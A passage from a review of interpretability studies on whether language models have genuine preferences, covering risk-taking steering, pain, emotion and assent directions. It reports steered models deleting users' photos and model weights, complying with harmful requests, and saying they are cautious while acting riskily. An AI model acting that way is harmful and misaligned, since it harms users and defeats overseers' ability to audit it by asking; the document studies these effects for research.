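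That conclusion goes too far, because a small share of a large effect can still be large. At the main dose, the thrill-seeking direction had about 6 per cent as much effect on self-report as its prompt did, but only about 1 per cent as much effect on behaviour. The prompt may influence the games through something the direction doesn't capture. The ratio alone can't settle this, because if the direction barely changed behaviour, a prompt effect a hundred times larger could still be small.

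The researchers recorded the directions for task instructions and the model's own choices at the moment of decision in a game, but took most of the directions for trait descriptions from neutral text. This difference could explain why the trait directions didn't affect the games. Kocielnik and colleagues answer that the methods ranked in a broadly similar order when tested with prompts, which involve no recording (a rank correlation of 0.62). That reduces the concern, although with only seven methods per model, the agreement wasn't significant within any single model.

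### Removing surface cues

Task instructions were the only source of directions that seemed to affect a disposition behind both what the model says and what it chooses. But "Flip as many cards as possible" is also an instruction to choose a large number, which could raise the model's score without changing its attitude to risk. The random-direction control can't detect this.

The researchers therefore built twelve directions for *surface cues*. Some contrast "Always turn over many cards" with "few cards", or "Always choose a large number" with "a small number" in reply to questions such as how many copies to print. Another contrasts counting 47 books with counting 2, and one keeps the number fixed but changes the objects from cards in a deck to boxes in a crate. Five more cover the questionnaires, including the rating format and the tendency to agree with particular statements.

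They then removed these cues from each steering direction before using it. For a single cue direction u of length 1, the new direction is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

This is the same calculation as ablation, but applied to the vector that the researchers add rather than to the model's own activations. *Retention* is their term for the share of the original effect that remains.

Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6), and the model's score rises by 1 for each unit along the first axis and by 0.5 for each unit along the second. The push then raises the score by 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the cue lies along the first axis, removing it from v leaves (0, 0.6), which raises the score by 0.3. Retention is 0.3/1.1, or about 27 per cent.

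Removing the part of a direction that overlaps with the cue can greatly reduce the direction's effect, even if the overlap is small. In the experiment, this removal shortened a task-instruction direction by 5 per cent but reduced its effect by 59 per cent. This can happen when the output is especially sensitive to the cue. For example, if a direction v is (0.31, 0.95), where the first axis is the cue, and the score is 4.4 times as sensitive to the first axis as to the second, removing the first component shortens v by 5 per cent but cuts its effect from about 2.3 to 0.95.

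With all twelve cues removed, task instructions kept 32 per cent of their effect on the games, with a 95 per cent interval of 18 to 47. Own choices kept 74 per cent. Most of the loss for task instructions came from cues about quantity:

| Cues removed from task instructions | Behavioural effect retained |
|---|---|
| Two quantity cues | 43% |
| Numerals | 58% |
| Rating format | 100% |
| Card vocabulary, with the number fixed | 102% |
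| All twelve | 32% |

A direction built from just the instruction to turn over many cards had a larger effect on the card game than one built from the instruction to take maximum risks.

The 32 per cent figure depends on how the researchers average across directions and models. Two other methods in the appendix give 14 and 17 per cent. The choice of method doesn't affect their main conclusion, because what remained never exceeded the random-direction control, even at eight times the main dose.

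Quantity may be more than a shortcut. In the card game, a player takes more risk by turning more cards, so removing "turn many cards" may also remove part of what "take risks" means there. The researchers acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. Having the player choose how many cards to leave face down would separate risk from quantity, because a push towards risk should lower that number, while a push towards large numbers should raise it.

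The 74 per cent for own choices shows that those directions do more than make a model pick a large number. But none of the twelve cues compares favourable card layouts with unfavourable ones. A model probably turns more cards when there are fewer loss cards, so the directions may partly represent how favourable the layout is rather than an appetite for risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that any cue they missed would make the retained effects look too large, so the true gap between self-report and behaviour is probably wider. This is right for task instructions, but for own choices, a missed cue would mean that the best evidence for an internal source of risky behaviour partly reflects that cue.

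### What the self-report directions carry

The trait directions and task instructions kept 64 to 66 per cent of their effect on the questionnaires after surface cues were removed, so these cues explain some but not most of what the models said about themselves.

One of the directions came from replies that a model wrote in character as a bold risk-taker. Pushing the model's activations along this direction raised its scores on all five personality traits, openness most of all. Even conscientiousness rose, though it should be lower in a risk-taker. The model seems to have claimed more of every trait instead of describing a coherent risk-taker, so the direction may not represent an attitude to risk.

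Another problem is that the wording of the personality descriptions overlaps with the Big Five questionnaire. By the researchers' closest-match measure, the overlap was about as great as for a control built from the questionnaire's own statements. If the words "outgoing" and "sociable" help to build a direction, it is unsurprising that pushing the model along that direction makes it agree that it is "outgoing, sociable". Kocielnik and colleagues accept that this objection is serious for that one direction. The other trait directions overlapped less.

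### How separate the two sets of directions are

The researchers compared directions by the absolute value of their *cosine*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way or opposite ways and 0 for vectors at right angles. Directions that changed the same kind of output were much more alike than directions that changed different kinds, by 0.41 on average. When the researchers removed the self-report directions from the behavioural ones, the behavioural directions based on task instructions kept 97 per cent of their effect on the games, and those based on a model's own choices kept 92 per cent.

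The removal result is more informative than the low cosine. Two directions may have a low cosine because the researchers built them from different material, and in this study the source of a direction and the output it changes are hard to separate. Low cosines also occur between directions with the same aim. In all four models, the directions built from the two kinds of task instruction resembled each other less than one of them resembled the direction built from the instruction to turn many cards. Within a model, most directions are also nearly at right angles to their own versions eight layers away.

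Several directions can also change the same output. Directions from risk descriptions kept an average of 72 per cent of their effect on self-report when the researchers removed one other self-report family at a time, but only 7 per cent when they removed the others together. The model seems to have several overlapping ways of arriving at a description of itself, rather than a single direction for reported risk.

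Ablation shows a less clear separation. When the researchers removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations, task instructions kept only 29 per cent of their effect on self-report, even though steering with those directions barely affects self-report. The researchers do not interpret this result, but it suggests that the two outputs share some processing later in the network, which would fit the second explanation better than the first.

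Ablating the twelve surface cues nearly abolished steering of self-report, with a median retention of −0.11, while ablating twelve random directions left it intact, at 0.99. But ablating the cues also changed the models' answers without steering, so it may have damaged their ability to give a numerical rating at all. The result therefore does not show that every self-report direction works through surface cues. Removing a cue from the steering vector avoids this problem, so the 64 to 66 per cent is a better guide to what the directions contain.

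Of the three explanations, a difference between the tests is the least likely, because an identical change to the activations still affected questionnaire answers and game choices differently. It can't be ruled out, since the activations already differed between the questionnaire and the game before the researchers made that change. It is still unclear whether the model has separate representations for reporting and taking risks, or one representation that affects them by two routes. No direction the researchers built changed both without help from surface cues, but they didn't try fitting one to games and questionnaires at the same time.

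### Making reports and choices agree or disagree

The researchers also combined a direction that changes a model's self-reported risk-taking with one that changes its actual risk-taking. Combinations chosen to move both the same way did so in 91 per cent of cases, and combinations chosen to move them in opposite directions did so in 69 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. Without steering, reported and actual risk-taking disagreed in 19 of 48 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

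Combining two directions that each affect mainly one output should produce roughly this result, so it adds less to the earlier findings than the percentages suggest. It does show that self-report and behaviour can be separated with little difficulty, which would have been impossible if one shared direction controlled both. In Qwen, they could be moved in opposite directions as easily as in the same direction. Separating them was hardest in Ministral, with a gap of 29 percentage points, and was harder where the behavioural direction also had some effect on self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-report and behaviour are coupled, but very weakly.

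"Opposite" refers to the direction of change. A model can report slightly less willingness to take risks while choosing slightly more cards, without calling itself cautious or gambling recklessly. The percentages leave out DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo because the self-report directions didn't raise scores on it in those two models. Including them lowers the overall rate of disagreement from 77 to about 71 per cent.

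A change inside the model can make it take more risks while its answers suggest it would take fewer, and nothing in these four models reliably prevents that. This is a serious weakness in auditing a model by asking about its attitudes.

### Evidence for a closer connection

An earlier experiment found that a direction fitted to a model's choices had more effect on its other answers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B choose 3,000 times between two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. They used the choices to estimate how strongly the model favoured each gamble, and fitted a direction that predicted this from its activations. Steering with this direction changed the model's choices on four classic gambles, such as $3,000 for certain against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. It also changed how risky the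 model rated 150 activities, including bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. A direction built from words like "danger" and "safety" barely affected its choices, which agrees with the later results.

This is only partial evidence for a shared attitude to risk. Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each test, layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, so they didn't make the same change to the activations in both. Rating how risky an activity is also differs from saying how willing one is to do it, since a skydiver and someone afraid of heights could both rate skydiving 6 out of 7 for risk.

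Training may link a model's descriptions of its preferences to its choices more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. GPT-4o also learned to report preferences it had acquired only from examples of choices. Training changes the model's weights, so it could alter self-descriptions and choices together even if no single direction in the original model controls both.

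We don't know how far the separation extends. Kocielnik and colleagues tested one trait in four small models and measured single answers, whereas an agent that trades shares would make a long series of decisions and see the results of each. Larger models might link their self-descriptions to their choices more closely, or might only be better at giving consistent answers. Telling these possibilities apart requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading proprietary models don't give to outside researchers.

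## Directions for pain, emotion and approval

Even if a model has no general direction for risk, it might have one for something broader, such as how good or bad a thing is. It would then use that direction for more than choosing between tasks. The preference vector in Gemma-3-27B gives some reason to suspect this, because it also scores true statements above false ones, although nobody trained it to. Researchers have also looked for a broad direction in descriptions of pain and pleasure, stories about emotions, and agreement with opinions.

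### A points game with pain and pleasure

Work on pain began with behavioural experiments. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a text game. The model aims to score as many points as possible and picks 1, 2 or 3, receiving that many points. In one version, picking 3 also brings momentary pain, which the prompt either rates from 1 to 10 or describes in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the other, picking 2 brings pleasure. The points, pain and pleasure are only described in the prompt, so the choices are stated preferences.

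Without pain or pleasure in the prompts, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. With them, four of the nine models made a trade-off on at least one scale, meaning most of their replies switched away from 3 once the intensity passed some threshold. For GPT-4o, each extra point of pain divided the odds of picking 3 by about five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided all pain, however mild, but almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training taught some models to avoid any mention of pain, which could hide a more graded response.

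Some results on the verbal scale were odd. Command R+, a model from Cohere, gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain, perhaps because it didn't treat "excruciating" as the stronger term.

If an animal puts up with extreme temperatures to reach better food, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it feels pain or pleasure. Keeling and colleagues say the same inference is weaker for language models, and they don't offer the game as a test of sentience. A model might represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate them, or the representation might motivate the model itself. They suggest that research on models' internal workings could help decide between these explanations.

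### Moving the choice between 2 and 3

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for such a representation in Gemma-2-9B-it. They studied the first 16 of its 42 layers. Before looking inside the model, they had it play the game:

| Version of the game | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for picking 3, as a number | 99% | 0% |
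| Pain for picking 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for picking 2, as a number | 98% | 1% |
| Pleasure for picking 2, in words | 0.3% | 99% |

This model avoids even the mildest pain, so it doesn't trade off pain against points. It gives up a point for pleasure only when the prompt rates the pleasure with a number.

Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two layers. But Bianco and Shiller tested the probes on the same prompts they had used for training, and one set of prompts contains the word "pain" where the other contains "pleasure". They compared the probes with a baseline that only counts words and pairs of words. Its AUC, the chance that a random item from one group scores above a random item from the other, was 0.259, which is worse than guessing, so they reversed the direction to get 0.741. Counting the word "pain"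 alone should separate the two sets perfectly, so the baseline probably has a fault, and its low score is not evidence that the probes found more than words.

Probes at the last token could also predict intensity, explaining up to about 80 per cent of the variation in the numerical ratings. But the prompt contains the rating as a numeral, so a probe could be detecting that. The verbal scale avoids this problem, and predicted and actual rankings on it correlated at up to 0.74 for pain and 0.86 for pleasure. The probes might still be detecting the meanings of words like "mild" and "intense" rather than anything the model uses to choose.

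To test what affects the choice, the researchers measured a *margin*:

m = score of "2" − score of "3"

These are the raw scores, or logits, that the model converts into probabilities. The odds of 2 against 3 are e^m, so the margin without steering, 1.25, gives odds of about 3.5 to 1. They then subtracted the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts, scaled the result to a vector v of length 1, and added ε times v at the prompt's last token. At layer 15, this gave the following dose-response curve:

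| Push ε | Margin | Chance of 2, counting only 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | −0.31 | 42% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 78% |
| +200 | 2.19 | 90% |

Pushes between −2 and 2 had almost no effect. The effect was about twice as large at one point in layer 14, where a push changed the margin by up to 2.00 in one direction and 2.19 in the other. At layer 13 the effect reversed, so pushing towards pleasure made 2 less likely.

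Ablating the direction at layer 15 lowered the margin by only 0.125, and overwriting the whole activation with the average for pain or pleasure prompts changed nothing. The researchers also replaced or removed the output of single attention heads, which carry information between tokens. No head they tested changed the margin by more than 0.063. Almost every margin they report is a multiple of this number, so a change of that size may be one rounding step in the model's arithmetic. Bianco and Shiller conclude that many components share the computation and that their direction gives only modest control over it.

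The shifts at layer 15, 0.94 and 1.56, may be too small to call even "modest", because a push in a random direction might produce similar ones. They ran no random-direction control, but a check on their method allows a rough estimate. In that check, they pushed along the direction that directly raises the score of "2" relative to "3". Small pushes raised the margin of "2" over "3" by 0.41 per unit, and a push of 200 raised it by about 50. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, so a random vector typically has about 1.7 per cent of its length along any given direction. A random push of 200 would therefore include about 3.3 units along the direction from "3" to "2", which could move the margin by about 1.4.

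Another problem is that the pleasure prompts single out 2 and the pain prompts single out 3, so v also points from prompts about 3 to prompts about 2. Moving activations along v could make "2" more likely without involving pleasure.

Gemma's own choices fit this explanation better than one based on pleasure. It already picks 2 in nearly all the pain prompts, so making a pain prompt more like a pleasure prompt should leave the choice at 2 or, if the prompt describes intensity in words, change it to 3. At most of the layers tested, the push towards pleasure made 2 more likely instead.

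A better test would name the options Red, Blue and Green, state the points separately, and vary which colour brings pain or pleasure. Researchers could also remove number cues from the direction before steering. In the risk experiments, doing so greatly reduced the effect of task instructions.

### A pain direction without digits

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used buttons with described consequences instead of digits. To find a direction for pain in each of 25 open models, they wrote 100 sentences about pain, including injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They also wrote 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removed from the result the directions along which the controls varied most.

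Steering with this direction changed choices far more than in the points game. After steering or fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent otherwise. The steered 32-billion-parameter model chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94 per cent of the time. Steering with random vectors or a fear vector of the same length produced far fewer harmful choices. The 32-billion-parameter model also answered factual questions as accurately as before, so steering had not simply impaired it.

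The steered models pressed the buttons even when doing so offered them nothing, so these results don't show a model seeking relief from pain. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly disrupts harm avoidance. Steering also made models express worthlessness and failure, so another possibility is that it makes the model play a more destructive character.

The pain direction responded when someone harmed the model but not when a user was suffering, while the directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. These findings do not rule out a single signal for good and bad, because the method subtracts fear and negative emotion when it builds the pain direction, which removes much of what pain shares with them.

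Barenholtz (2026) reports in *World Properties without World Models* that when the comparison is with neutral sentences instead, the pain direction's cosine with fear rises from 0.12 to 0.58, and its cosine with negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77. Pain and other unpleasant states therefore share a large component.

Barenholtz also found this pattern without a language model's activations, using static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging the lists over a sentence ignores word order and context, yet a direction built from the averages separated pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. The language models reached 0.91 to 1.00 and were also much better at separating pain from intense positive experiences. Much of a good-or-bad signal can therefore come from vocabulary, though Barenholtz points out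 that this comparison can't explain the effects of steering.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had access to the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's proprietary models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they looked for directions for 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about 205,000 in all, and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions that explained half of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

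The stories do not rule out the vocabulary explanation. Barenholtz applied static word vectors to similar stories about twelve emotions, written under instructions not to name the emotion. The vectors still distinguished each emotion from the others with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88.

But another of Anthropic's tests is harder to explain this way. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams alters only one digit but makes the dose dangerous. With the higher dose, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, so the model must combine the number with the rest of the message.

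The preference experiment used 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. For all 4,032 ordered pairs, the researchers asked Claude which activity it would prefer and compared the scores it gave the answers A and B. Claude didn't carry out the activities, so these are stated preferences. The researchers converted the preferences into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and the fraud 583.

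In a separate prompt, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured its activations along the emotion directions while it read the activity's description. Activities with higher scores along the "blissful" direction tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

The negative correlation could arise even if Claude had no preferences. Defrauding old people is a hostile act, so a direction that only represents hostility would be active for that request, and Claude has been trained to reject such requests. The 64 activities include whole categories of unsafe and misaligned behaviour, which would strengthen such a correlation. Correlations within the harmless categories would be more informative.

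The researchers then steered half of the activities with one emotion at a time and left the other half unchanged. The vector they added was half the average length of the activations. Relative to activation length, this was about eight times the largest addition in the main tests of Gemma's preference vector.

| Direction added to an activity | Average change in Elo | Chance of beating a formerly equal activity |
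|---|---|---|
| Blissful | +212 | 77% |
| Hostile | −303 | 15% |

The last column uses the standard Elo formula. These changes are substantial for similar activities, but small compared with the gap of almost 1,900 points between being trusted and committing fraud.

Across the 35 emotions tested this way, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector correlated at 0.85 with how strongly that emotion had originally correlated with preference. This is better evidence than one comparison with a random direction. All 35 vectors came from the same method and had the same strength, so a general disturbance wouldn't explain why some raised preferences and others lowered them, roughly as predicted.

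The 35 tests aren't independent, though. The emotion vectors vary most along a direction from fear to joy, and their positions along it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Steering with "blissful" may therefore raise preferences only because bliss is pleasant. Researchers could test this by removing this direction from each vector and steering with what is left. If the effects disappeared, that would be evidence for a broad signal for good and bad rather than many separate emotional influences.

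Steering could also change how Claude interprets an activity. Steering towards hostility, for example, might make formatting a table look like part of a hostile act, which Claude would avoid because it already prefers to avoid such acts. Its choice would then change while its preferences stayed the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble an emotional person's and depend on these representations. They say this doesn't imply subjective experience. They also found that the directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, and found no lasting emotional state of the Assistant in its activity.

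### One axis for opinions, headlines and facts

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) describe a more general direction in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gave it 175 opinion statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model responded by choosing A (support) or B (oppose), or by giving a rating from 0 to 9.

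To find an axis, they used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using the model's answers. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation at the last token, and positions along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component came close. They ran the analysis on a set of statements with roughly equal numbers of supportive and opposing answers, which helps the difference between those answers stand out.

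An axis found at the last token could represent the letter A rather than support. Ratings provide one check, because the model answers them with a digit. The axes from the two formats were close but not identical, with a similarity of 0.761. But a higher rating also means more support, so the axis from ratings could reflect the size of the number.

Steering gives stronger evidence against an explanation based on letters or digits. Lu, Song and Wang took the axis from the A-or-B opinions and pushed along it while the model judged news headlines, answering M for positive or N for negative. Increasing the push by half the strength of their strongest push raised the probability of "positive" by about 37 percentage points. They had used the opinions, not the headlines, to choose a range of pushes over which support rose steadily, so a smooth curve was guaranteed only for the opinions.

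They also asked the model to choose between two words with no other context. The push shifted choices in pairs such as "happy" and "sad", but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The neutral pairs are a useful control, because a general disturbance should affect them too.

The researchers next had the model judge whether statements about the alphabet, such as "a" coming before "b", were right or wrong, and extracted a truth axis from its activations in the same way. The statements' scores on the truth axis and the opinion axis correlated at 0.995. For words with positive or negative meanings, scores on the opinion axis and on a separate axis for positive and negative words correlated at 0.964. Based on these results, the researchers named the opinion axis the *Valence-Assent Axis*, where valence is how good something is and assent is agreement that it is true.

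These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. The opinion axis itself correlates at only 0.640 with the truth axis and 0.556 with the word axis. If we treat these as cosines, the axes are about 50 and 56 degrees apart. Scores can correlate perfectly even when the directions are 50 degrees apart. For example, if all the activations in the alphabet task lay on the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), an activation at (x, 0) would score x along (1, 0) and 0.64x along (0.64, 0.77). The axes overlap substantially, but they may also have parts specific to opinions, words and facts.

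The researchers repeated the main tests on seven other models, and steering moved judgements of both opinions and headlines in all of them. They also tested whether positions along the axis were better at predicting the correct answers to the alphabet questions or the model's own answers. The table shows four of the eight models, with AUC in the last two columns.

| Model | Answers correct | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth |
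|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In all but the largest of the eight models, position on the axis predicted the model's upcoming answer better than it predicted whether the statement was true. Gemma-2 9B's answers were correct only about half the time, but its position on the axis perfectly separated the statements it labeled right from those it labeled wrong.

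Steering against the truth also changed the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a model was asked whether toads are frogs, its reasoning focused on the differences between them if it was steered towards "no", and on their shared biological group if it was steered towards "yes". The reasoning didn't always match the steered answer. Qwen2.5-14B once correctly wrote that "house" comes before "ice" in the alphabet, then answered that it was right to put "ice" first.

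### Liking something or saying yes to it

The last example is hard to describe as a change in what the model likes. The push seems to have made it more willing to say "right", regardless of its reasoning. A general readiness to say yes could also explain why the axis affects both opinions and factual judgements, because "support", "right" and "yes" are all affirmative answers. Lu, Song and Wang describe the axis as a control signal for assent. They predict that it will have little effect on a question such as 3 + 8, where the model has nothing to accept or reject.

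The headlines fit this reading less well, because a model can classify a report of a disaster as negative and still treat it as true. The question "Happy or sad?" also contains no claim to agree with. But "positive" is close to an affirmative word, and the list of word pairs also includes "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose". Separate results for words about feelings and words about accuracy would show whether the axis moves both equally.

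The emotion experiment is stronger evidence for liking because Claude had to choose between two activities, presented in both orders, and a general tendency to say yes wouldn't favor either one. The same is true of Gemma's choices between tasks. In both experiments, though, changing the activations on one option's words might only mark that option for selection, without making the model like it more. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion directions influence sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, so even directions that come from stories about feelings might affect agreement.

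Questions in which a favourable attitude calls for a negative answer would separate these readings. Suppose a researcher pushes only on the words that name X, in the direction that seems to mean "good":

| Question | If the push makes X more attractive | If it increases readiness to say yes | If it marks X for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should X be legal? | More "yes" | More "yes" | No clear prediction |
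| Should X be banned? | More "no" | More "yes" | No clear prediction |
| Would you prefer X or Y? | More X | No clear prediction | More X |
| Would you rather avoid X or Y? | More Y | No clear prediction | More X |

Lu, Song and Wang applied their push to every token, so a model that became more supportive of banning something might have come to like the ban itself. Their set of debatable statements already includes calls to abolish tipping, ban unpaid internships and legalise online gambling. These statements could serve as a first test if the push were applied only to the words for tipping, internships or gambling.

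A task-preference vector may be a special case of such an axis, but testing this requires both directions from the same model. The main preference vector comes from Gemma-3-27B. Tagliabue and colleagues also extracted a pain direction from that model, but the studies of emotion and assent used other models. A researcher could extract an agreement axis from opinions in Gemma-3-27B, remove that axis's component from the preference vector, rescale the remainder to the vector's original length, and use it to steer task choices. If Gemma still chose the steered task almost every time, its choices would not depend on the part that the vector shares with agreement.

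## Genuine values or surface cues: the experiments compared

No direction found inside a model has passed every test that would distinguish a preference from a surface cue, though the preference vector in Gemma-3-27B comes closest. The table compares nine studies on five such tests. A dash means the researchers report no result for that test.

| Study | Stable under rewording | Better than a text-only baseline | Follows a changed preference while the option stays fixed | Moves choice more than random directions | Carries over |
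|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues (utilities) | Answers yes, on two models; probes – | – | – | No steering | – |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues (time) | Answers often reverse with option order; direction – | – | – | – | Yes, to written advice |
| Gilg and colleagues (tasks) | Partly | Yes, on most comparisons | Yes | Yes on Gemma, no clear effect on Qwen | Across personas on Gemma, not to a fine-tuned Qwen |
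| Zhu and colleagues (gambles) | – | – | – | Beats a direction built from danger words | To ratings of risk, at another layer |
| Kocielnik and colleagues (own choices in games) | Partly | Removed surface cues instead | – | Yes, in all 16 cases | Hardly: 7% of the effect on the other game |
| Bianco and Shiller (points game) | No: numbers and words gave different choices | Baseline probably faulty | – | – | – |
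| Tagliabue and colleagues (pain) | – | Yes, in a later comparison | – | Yes | From sentences to button presses |
| Sofroniew and colleagues (emotions) | – | – | – | Compared 35 emotion directions with each other | From stories to choices of activity |
| Lu, Song and Wang (assent) | Similar axes from two answer formats | – | – | Neutral word pairs as a control | To headlines and single words |

Only Gilg and colleagues changed a model's preferences while keeping the options the same. Without that test, researchers can't tell whether a direction represents a preference for maths over fraud or only the difference between the two topics.

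The other large gap is that researchers have tested rewording mainly on answers, and have rarely checked whether a direction stays the same when the question changes. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the texts from which they built their directions, but averaged the results. Gilg and colleagues varied the pool of tasks by leaving out one of their five datasets at a time, then refitted the utilities and retrained the probe. The new directions had cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original, or angles of about 45 to 16 degrees.

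Dropping a set of ordinary short instructions changed the direction most, and dropping the main set of harmful requests changed it least. That counts somewhat against the idea that the direction mostly separates harmful tasks from harmless ones, although the remaining datasets also include ethically doubtful prompts. Repeating the exercise with a different question, such as which task Gemma would rather skip, would directly test the effect of rewording.

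### The argument for genuine values

The case for genuine values can be set out in four premises:

1. An internal state predicts which options the model will choose.
2. The state changes when the model's evaluation of an option changes, even if the option stays the same.
3. Changing the state changes the choice.
4. A state that does all of this is doing the work of a preference.

Prediction is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. Gemma's preferences can be predicted from its internal activations, but this would also be true if the activations encoded only a detailed description of each task. Gilg and colleagues' comparison with a text encoder only partly rules that out.

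An internal state that changes along with a model's evaluations is harder to dismiss as a response to surface cues. The usual objection is that the prompt also changes the description of what the character would enjoy, so the state might track only that. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Gilg and colleagues told models to be a Democrat or a Republican and scored statements of political opinion with the preference vector. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the scores of liberal and conservative statements swapped between the two personas. On Gemma, the vector separated the statements strongly under the Democrat prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one. If the score measured only how well a statement suits the character described, Gemma's scores should have reversed as Qwen's did. Something else seems to influence the score, perhaps a leaning that the Assistant brings to the role or just a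 weaker portrayal of Republicans.

Steering shows that the state can cause choices, and two further results suggest that it does more than mark one of two tasks for selection. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector at every token, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 per cent. They also wrote nine long business scenarios that each hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition, and a harmless twin of each. Without steering, Gemma never flagged the twins. When the researchers subtracted the vector from the words that had replaced the problem, Gemma invented an ethical issue in 49 per cent of replies. When they subtracted it from a neutral passage of similar length instead, the rate was 2 per cent. With five replies per scenario, these rates correspond to roughly 22 and 1 of 45 replies.

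Gemma wasn't given a pair of options in these scenarios, so a signal for "the one to pick" can't explain what it did. Either a signal for good and bad or one for acceptable and unacceptable explains it well.

The causal premise is only half established. Steering shows that this state can affect Gemma's choices, but the argument needs Gemma to use the state when nobody is steering, and removing the direction barely changed those choices. Copies of the same information elsewhere in the model may explain that result, but no one has yet tested this by removing them too.

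A chess program is a useful test of the last premise. The program gives each position a score, which predicts its moves, changes when the same move becomes good or bad in a new position, and leads to a different move if a programmer edits the score. Anyone who denies that the program values anything must require more than these properties. If the properties are enough for a thin kind of preference, Gemma can be granted one too, but calling that preference "genuine" then does little to support a claim about Gemma's welfare.

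### The argument for surface cues

The opposing argument is that if a value can't change with surface cues, the experiments have found no values. Stated preferences shift with option order, answer format and wording, and activation directions that seem to represent a disposition can turn out to carry cues about numbers instead.

There is solid evidence that models often reverse their answers when two options are close and do so much less often when the options are far apart, so instability in one comparison is weak evidence of instability in another. The evidence about activation directions is mixed. Quantity cues account for most of the effect of task instructions on a model's gambling, but a direction built from the model's own choices keeps about three quarters of its effect without those cues.

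The claim that a value can't change with wording is the weakest part of the argument, because human preferences change with wording too. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One response would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the certain option, compared with 22 per cent of another group who read the same options described in terms of deaths. Few people would conclude from this difference that the participants didn't care whether others lived.

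That shift of 50 percentage points is not far below the 64-point shift that Wang and Zhang found across 82 language models when they reworded a vote. The two problems differ, so the similarity between the numbers means little, but a large framing effect doesn't rule out values.

People still differ from models here, because we have a lot of other evidence about what people value. They make sacrifices, persist when it is difficult, and regret what they have done. So when framing changes their choices, we still have good reason to believe they have underlying values. For many models, forced choices are most of the evidence, and if those choices change with the format, there may be little evidence left of underlying values.

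A more careful version of the surface reading is that researchers should attribute a choice to a cue when the cue predicts it as well as a preference would. This version doesn't depend on the claim that values never shift, and it explains Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to choose whichever task came first. It is harder to apply to the biography in which editing one sentence changed Gemma's scores, because the cue would have to be something like "how much this character would enjoy the task". That cue is so close to a preference that the two readings may differ only in name.

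### The best probe may be the wrong thing to push

Both arguments rely on directions that researchers fitted to predict something and then reused for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the same direction is best for both prediction and steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, not preferences, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

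They compared a whole family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in mean activation between texts with and without the property, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. I is the identity matrix, so λI adds the same amount, λ, to the variance of every activation. A small λ gives a direction that puts less weight on noisy activations, as a good probe does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference in means.

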